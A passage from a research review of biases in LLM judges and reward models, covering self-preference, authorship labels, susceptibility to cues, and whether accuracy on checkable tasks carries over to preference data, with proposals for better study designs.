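On tasks without an answer key, the matching depends on labels from other models. A panel of three models labeled AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, and any preference the panel shares with a judge affects the result. GPT-5 labeled the news summaries. On those, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries, the reverse of self-preference. But GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and a newer model's summary can be better than GPT-4's even when both lose to the same opponent.

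The baseline helps identify why a judge favors its own answers, but this favoritism can distort rankings even when the cause isn't a bias toward itself. Suppose a judge and another model each solve 80% of questions, independently of each other, and both compete with an opponent that is always right. The judge errs only on the 20% of questions it can't solve, where it picks the wrong answer half the time, whoever wrote it. Its own answer is wrong on all of those questions, so it wins undeservedly on 20% × 50% = 10% of all questions. The other model is wrong on only a fifth of those questions, so it wins undeservedly on 20% × 20% × 50% = 2%. A leaderboard run by this judge would therefore favor the judge over the other model, even though the judge's surplus is zero.

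### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. On MATH500, explaining step by step before the verdict lowered the harmful rate from 59.5% to 27.0% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. Versions of these models trained for long reasoning had even lower rates, 24.0% and 34.6%, but they judged their own new answers, so their rates are based on a different set of mistakes.

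Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and called the benefit inconsistent. The table gives the surplus in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
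| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

These figures are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion is. With reasoning, the surplus fell in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on MMLU, where the paper describes a rise. The paper is describing the harmful rate before the baseline is subtracted, and that rate rose for four of the five judges. On MMLU, reasoning seems to have made judges more likely to pick a wrong answer but less biased towards their own.

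The two studies disagree even before accounting for the baseline. For Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500, reasoning lowered the harmful rate by more than half in the first study and raised it from 35.7% to 45.9% in the second. Different scoring may explain part of this. Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, so a judge that contradicts itself gets about 50%, while the first study would not count a tie as the judge choosing its own answer. The second study also seems to use different sets of failures with and without reasoning, since it lists 102 and 24 respectively for Qwen2.5 32B. A proper comparison would give each judge the same wrong answers in both conditions.

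### Comparing answers of equal quality

Without an answer key, researchers can look for pairs of equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

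Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The measure is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. For the baseline, the researchers took pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the judge chose it both times.

| Judge | Chose itself both times | Baseline | Difference |
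|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. Stronger models did not reliably show less self-preference.

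The baseline can't remove the effect of general tastes in style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. If the target is equally likely to be either answer, the expected baseline is (1 − *f*)/2 whatever style the judge likes, where *f* is the share of pairs on which the judge reverses its verdict. The same formula applies to a judge that can't tell right from wrong on JudgeBench. The baseline usefully corrects for inconsistency, but a judge that both likes and writes lists would still seem to favor itself. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help. If they chose LongCat's answers as often as LongCat did, its preference would probably be due to the answers rather than their author.

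The scores used to define "equal quality" are also rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defines a tie. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable agreement for hard cases, but answers rated as equal may still differ in quality.

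To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority choice. Across four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, the measured bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised the bias slightly.

Scoring answers against separate criteria doesn't remove self-preference, especially if the criteria are vague. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that scored answers against the rubrics of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. Bias was comparatively low on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify.

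Incomplete reference answers leave similar room for bias. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 grade the same answers to puzzles. It calculated a family bonus, the accuracy a judge gives models from its own family minus the average accuracy the other two judges give those same models. When the reference solutions were fragmentary, Opus 4.8 had a bonus of 1.4 points, which is small but could decide a close ranking.

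### What does an authorship label do?

Researchers can't change who wrote an answer, but they can change what they tell the judge about its author. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with summaries from two datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own when the researchers swapped the labels. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2, swapping had no clear effect.

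Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had the models choose prepared sentences instead of writing their own. Each sentence gave a story ingredient, such as a description of a character or an event, and each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a list of 200. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

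Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some selections were popular with almost every judge, including those by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent self-preference. The researchers estimated the effect of authorship while allowing for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. The remaining preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges, and 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

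For the labeled test, they matched each judge's own selections with others that it had scored almost equally when it saw no labels. They then presented every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
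| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while true authorship made almost no difference. The small authorship effect is partly a result of the matching, which had already removed any difference in the judge's unlabeled scores. The label effect is much stronger evidence because the same selection received both labels.

All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges gave higher scores under "own" and lower scores under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labeled as another model's.

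Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't just make judges more generous. Judges may associate their own ideas with originality and with being hard to carry out, though the experiment can't show this.

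These results concern judges that receive an explicit label, so they don't explain self-preference in anonymous comparisons. They matter when a model reviews its own draft and the prompt labels it as such. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with verifiable answers, where a label might have less effect because the judge can check the answer. Researchers could test this with JudgeBench pairs by labeling the wrong answer as the judge's own in one run and as another model's in the next. If the judge picked the wrong answer more often in the first run, the answer's quality and style could not explain the difference.

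## Do findings on one kind of data carry over to the other?

A developer might test a judge on mathematics, where mistakes are easy to count, and then use it to grade essays. This is safe only if both the judge's accuracy and its resistance to cues carry over. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, but a judge can be accurate on both kinds of data and still be swayed by a fake citation on one of them.

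### One benchmark with both kinds of label

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its preference part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. Its checkable part has 2,555 prompts from benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 answers and a program marked them. Accuracy on this part is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the reward model or judge prefers the right one.

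The table shows both accuracies for nine reward models. The last column comes from a training experiment described below.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checked answers | Accuracy on votes | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 60.6% | 1189 |
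| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 59.3% | 1172 |

The two accuracies have a correlation of about 0.74 across the nine reward models, but this depends on Athene 70B, the best on both halves, and Skywork Gemma, the worst on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.15. Those seven are within four points of each other on checked answers, so the low correlation is hardly evidence against carry-over. Still, a checkable test can identify a very good or very bad reward model without being much help in ranking the ones in between.

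Answer length is one reason the two halves can disagree. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes but only 46% of the checked labels, and 31% of those in coding. A bias toward longer answers can therefore raise a judge's score on votes while lowering it on coding. OffsetBias, which its developers trained on data meant to remove such biases, ranked second among the nine on checked answers but scored slightly below the length baseline on votes.

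OffsetBias's training may still have worked. On pairs where voters chose the shorter answer, its accuracy fell only from 59.1% to 54.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 67.7% to 52.7%. This isn't a clean test of bias, because the shorter answers may have won narrowly. But it suggests that overall accuracy on votes can hide a judge's resistance to length bias, even though that resistance improves accuracy on the half of the data with checkable answers.

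The effect of a prompt doesn't carry over reliably either. With the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9 points higher on checked answers than with a prompt from AlpacaEval, but only 2 points higher on votes. With the same change of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 4 points higher on checked answers and 1 point lower on votes.

### Which accuracy predicts better training?

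Frick and colleagues also tested which measurements predict whether a reward model is useful in training. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine reward models scored the answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes on them and three Llama models without this training.

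In Frick and colleagues' paper, preference accuracy was the best predictor of the resulting Arena scores. Calculated from the published accuracies, the correlation with those scores is about 0.71 for votes and 0.66 for checked answers, averaged over the five subjects. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall, and 0.80 with more weight on the categories where each reward model was weakest. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any weak spot.

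The difference between 0.71 and 0.66 means very little with nine reward models, because the 95% intervals run from about 0.09 to 0.93 and from about 0 to 0.92, respectively. The outcomes were also close together. The best and worst Arena scores were 44 points apart, which gives the best an expected win rate of about 56% against the worst.

Preference accuracy also had an advantage because its labels and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final scores for style, the correlations for preference accuracy fell slightly, while those for checked answers didn't change. Preference accuracy may therefore have partly predicted voters' taste in style.

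How well a judge would work for training may not predict how well it ranks models for a leaderboard. Skywork Gemma had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models in the data had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests choosing a reward model for training by its accuracy, and a judge for evaluation by how closely its rankings agree with the voters' rankings.

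A reward model's accuracy also seems to matter less for training once the reward model is reasonably good. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared them on nine standard tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models.

All of this tests usefulness in training, not bias. Nobody added a cue and compared verdicts before and after.

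### Lower scores on open-ended tasks

Some reward models do much worse when the easy signs of quality are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) built pairs of creative and persuasive texts without grammatical errors, factual mistakes or differences in length. Reward models that reach 95% on the older RewardBench averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely above chance. Reward models that write out their reasoning did considerably better. The low score could mean the ordinary reward models had relied on errors and length, or that they can't recognise good writing.

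In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), seven reward models scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on everyday subjective questions. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored nearly the same on the subjective questions.

Disagreement among people could produce much of this narrowing. The paper estimates that people split about 70 to 30 on such questions. If 30% of labels go against the majority at random, the formula for wrong labels multiplies every difference by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A spread of 25 points would become 10, close to the 8.7 observed. The calculation is rough because the two tests differ in more than their labels, but it shows that ability could carry over quite well and still be hard to see in the scores.

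### BiasScope's training experiment

Training a judge to resist cues on one kind of data and testing it on the other would give more direct evidence. *BiasScope* partly does this. Lai and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset with GPT-4's scores, and had their teacher model rewrite rejected answers to show the biases their search had found. They then trained two judges with DPO on either the original or the augmented data. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

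| Judge and training | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 2.2% | 35.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B, original pairs | 3.6% | 44.2% | 16.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with injected biases | 2.5% | 35.5% | 5.1% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 4.4% | 46.0% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original pairs | 6.4% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
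| Llama 3.1 8B, with injected biases | 3.6% | 48.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

Training on the original preferences made both judges worse, while training on the preferences with injected biases made them better than they were before training. Lai and colleagues conclude that the original preferences may mislead the judge and that the augmented ones agree better with factual correctness. But rewriting the answers didn't change their labels, so it more likely helped by breaking a link between style and label. If chosen answers tend to be longer or more polished, a judge can learn to reward length and polish. Once many rejected answers have those features too, length and polish no longer help the judge predict the label.

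Compared with no extra training, the gains are only 1.0 and 1.2 points. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so if the training changed 10% of the verdicts, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 points. Most of the improvement is in reasoning, which includes pairs of correct and faulty programs, and both judges made more errors on safety. Training on preference pairs may therefore help on checkable questions, but these results give little reason to expect the same benefit on open-ended ones.

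RewardBench is also a poor choice for testing transfer, because the search found the biases there. The training pairs came from elsewhere, so the judges didn't simply memorize the test. But the training targeted weaknesses that RewardBench's questions had exposed, so the gain could be smaller on new questions. JudgeBench wouldn't be fully independent either, since Lai and colleagues used it to decide which biases to keep.

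Lai and colleagues also didn't test whether a cue still sways the trained judges; they measured accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs. And they didn't train a comparison judge on rejected answers that the teacher had only polished, so better writing alone could explain the gain.

### The same judges and cues on both kinds of task

If resistance carries over, the judges that resist a cue best on one kind of data should also resist it best on the other. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* allows a rough check. The table gives the share of verdicts each judge kept, averaged over four datasets of each kind.

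| Judge | Majority opinion, preference | Majority opinion, factual | Authority, preference | Authority, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 71% | 91% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| R1-70b | 67% | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 81% | 91% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 76% | 94% | 55% |

GPT-4o resisted majority opinion best on preference data but ranked fourth of the five judges on factual questions. Llama resisted authority best on preference data but kept barely half of its verdicts on factual questions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of data is about −0.1 for majority opinion and 0.1 for authority. Five judges are too few to rule out a link, and the factual questions had ten options, which makes guesses less stable. Still, anyone who chose a judge for one kind of data based on these results for the other could easily have chosen badly.

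*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, which used two options throughout, also found a reversal. When a passage argued for the wrong answer, reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual pairs but less robust on preference pairs. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B were among the most accurate and robust models overall, so some judges may resist these cues on both kinds of data.

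*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) complicates the comparison with a test of simpler cues. The researchers gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. A sentence after each pair described, for example, one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and measured how far the judges' choices shifted. If a judge picks the first answer in 65% of pairs when it is labeled new and in 35% when it is labeled old, the shift is 30 points.

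The average shift was 18 points on factual questions and 23 on creative writing. Individual judges varied considerably, as the results for four of them show.

| Judge | "New" over "old", factual | "New" over "old", creative | "Human" over "LLM", factual | "Human" over "LLM", creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 | 7 | 25 |
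| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 14 | 6 | 11 |

For all four judges, the date mattered more on factual questions and human authorship more in creative writing, though Gemini's differences are small. Marioriyad and colleagues list recency among the cues with a stronger effect on creative writing, but it affected five of their six judges less there. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported that authorship has more influence in creative writing and recency more in factual questions.

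A possible reason is that the same label means different things in the two settings. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but age doesn't make a story worse. Readers may also care more about whether a person wrote a story than whether a person wrote an explanation of how magnets work. The labels were false, but a judge that treated them as true would have had some reason to use the date on factual questions.

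The judges also mentioned the labels in about 10% of their explanations on factual questions and 2% on creative writing. Someone who checked for bias by reading explanations would therefore find less of it on creative writing, where the average shift was larger.

The ELI5 pairs have no answer key because both answers are ordinary replies that people wrote on Reddit. The study therefore compares factual subjects with creative ones, rather than verifiable answers with preference labels.

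### What would a fair comparison need?

To settle the question, a study would need to use the same cues on both kinds of data, keep the format and number of options the same, match pairs on difficulty, repeat runs without a cue, include a neutral change as a control, and have people compare the same altered pairs. The table shows which of these six conditions the closest studies meet.

| Study | Same cues | Same format | Matched difficulty | Runs without a cue | Neutral control | People |
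|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lukassen and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

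The studies marked "Partly" fall short in different ways. Lukassen and colleagues adjusted for the judge's confidence but didn't match the two sets. They also added a neutral note, "software engineer", as a control for notes about identity. For decision models, notes naming groups such as refugees changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did. Without that control, the changes would have looked like a small bias about identity. They had no such control for rewritten answers. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* used two options everywhere, but its factual options were often a few words long. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled both answers each time, so the presence of a label alone can't explain the shift.

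Other studies meet some of the conditions on one kind of data. Zhou and colleagues controlled for length when selecting preference pairs for other cues, and Soumik showed people 30 of his formatted and plain pairs. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges.

A full study could start with 400 pairs that have a verified right answer and 400 open-ended pairs that have several votes each. Each pair would contain two complete answers by a model that isn't among the judges. Each judge would first evaluate every pair ten times without a cue, five times in each order. Researchers would use some of those runs to match the two sets on difficulty and the rest to measure noise.

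The researchers would then pick one answer in each pair at random and write two new versions of it, one that includes the cue and one neutral rewrite of the same length. Suppose a judge chooses the selected answer in 50% of the original pairs, 54% after the neutral rewrite and 62% with the cue. The rewriting accounts for 4 percentage points and the cue for 8.

Each person would see only one version of a pair, so nobody would compare the same pair twice. With 200 pairs from each set, two versions and five people per version, this would take 4,000 verdicts, about a third of the number of votes in PPE's training experiment. The results would show whether the cue sways people as much as it sways the judge.

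To find out whether the ranking of judges carries over, the study would also need precise measurements and many judges. Noise weakens the correlation between the effects on the two kinds of data:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the measured variation between judges that is real in each set. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, about what the earlier worked example gave for 100 pairs. Then both shares are 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61, and even perfect carry-over would look like a correlation of 0.61. With 400 pairs, the standard error halves and the figure rises to 0.86. The 95% interval around 0.86 would run from about −0.1 to 0.99 with five judges, and from 0.67 to 0.94 with twenty.

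A smaller version could start with cues from fixed templates, such as a claimed majority, an irrelevant remark or a model's name. Researchers could add these to JudgeBench and Arena pairs without rewriting anything, and use a sentence unrelated to quality as the neutral control.
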